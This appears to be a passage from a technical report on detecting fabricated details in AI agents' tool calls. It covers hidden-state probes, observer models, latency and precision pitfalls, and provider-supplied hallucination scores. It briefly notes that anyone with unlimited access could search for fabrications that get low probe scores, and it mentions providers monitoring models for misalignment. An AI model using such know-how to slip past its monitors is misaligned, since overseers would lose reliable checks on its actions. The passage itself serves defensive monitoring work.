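Suppose a closed model cites a real but obscure court case that the observer has never encountered. The observer may be unable to distinguish the citation from an invented one. The closed model's hidden states might distinguish a remembered case from a guess, because the memory is stored in its weights. An observer with a search engine could also check whether the case exists, but it would no longer be a fast detector.

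The small loss between models could also overstate how well observers detect fabrication. Obeso and colleagues' probes may have partly learned to flag obscure details because of their web-search labels. Many models can recognise that a name is obscure, so such probes would transfer well between models even without detecting fabrication.

For answers based on documents, nobody has yet compared detection with and without access to the generator's hidden states under the same conditions. *Grounding Probes* did not train a probe on the generators' own hidden states, although this was possible for the four open models, but not for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo.

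### Using an observer with a live agent

The most important text that an observer cannot see is the agent's reasoning. If the model reasons that the traveller "probably means the Friday" and then books it, the guess appears in the reasoning but not in the call. Without the reasoning, Lu and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence method would have nothing to score. A summary of the reasoning might preserve the guess, but a different model wrote it, so an error in the summary could come from either model. Customers cannot rely on asking for the reasoning in the answer, because Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such requests.

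Time is less of an obstacle when the customer's own software runs the tools, because it can hold a finished call for the 60 to 198 milliseconds that an observer took on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. An observer could also process the text as it arrives, leaving less to do at the end. But if the tool runs on the provider's servers, as web search does at Anthropic, the customer may not see the call until the tool has run.

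The published observers have scored only finished answers and would need several changes to work on tool calls. *Grounding Probes* cuts inputs to 4,096 tokens by removing text from the end, where the response is. None of the test inputs was long enough for this to matter, but in a long agent conversation it would remove the tool call and leave only the earlier text. Averaging over the response may also dilute a small error, since an invented date might account for only six tokens in a 40-token call. A token-level probe like that of Obeso and colleagues would suit tool calls better, but its training covered facts about the world, not the user's wishes.

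Like other detectors, observers need training examples from the operator's own kind of task. In *Grounding Probes*, probes trained on general question answering without documents had an AUROC at least 0.08 lower, even though they had 6 to 28 times as many examples. Numerical precision can matter just as much. Accidentally running an observer at a different precision from the one used in training lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16, so an operator who compresses the observer to save memory would have to refit and retest the probe.

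Closed models can also limit how an operator responds to an alarm. Cheng and colleagues reduced tool bypass by forcing the model to call a tool whenever their probe predicted that it needed one. According to Anthropic, several of its newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, reject requests that force a tool call. With these models, the operator can only ask the model to try again.

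### Could the provider supply the score?

A provider could run a probe itself and return only the result. The customer would receive one number per tool call, or one per argument, instead of thousands per token. The probe could also cover the hidden reasoning, and it would avoid the second pass through another model.

HaluGate shows one way to report a detector's results to a customer's software. It can put them in the response's headers, the short fields that accompany a reply on the web. The headers contain the suspicious spans, the number of contradictions and a severity grade, which the customer's software uses to determine whether to show a warning, send the response to a person or block it. HaluGate's results come from text classifiers, but the same headers could carry a probe's score. A company that hosts open-weight models could add such a probe without the original developer's help.

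Providers may have reasons not to share these scores. Anthropic withholds raw reasoning to prevent misuse, and a score could be misused too, although it reveals far less. Someone with unlimited access could search for fabrications that receive low scores, or use the scores to choose training data for a competing model. The provider would also need to train and test a new probe for every model it releases.

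Customers could test the score without access to the hidden states by labeling a random sample of their agent's calls and measuring recall and false positives. They would need to repeat the test whenever the model or the probe changed, because an update could shift the scores and make the old threshold useless. If each score came with a version number, they would know when to retest.

Providers already monitor their models for other purposes. OpenAI says its systems check GPT-6 Astra for misalignment and trigger alerts when necessary. These checks run asynchronously, so the model does not wait for them. A hallucination score, however, would have to arrive with the tool call for the customer's software to pause the booking.
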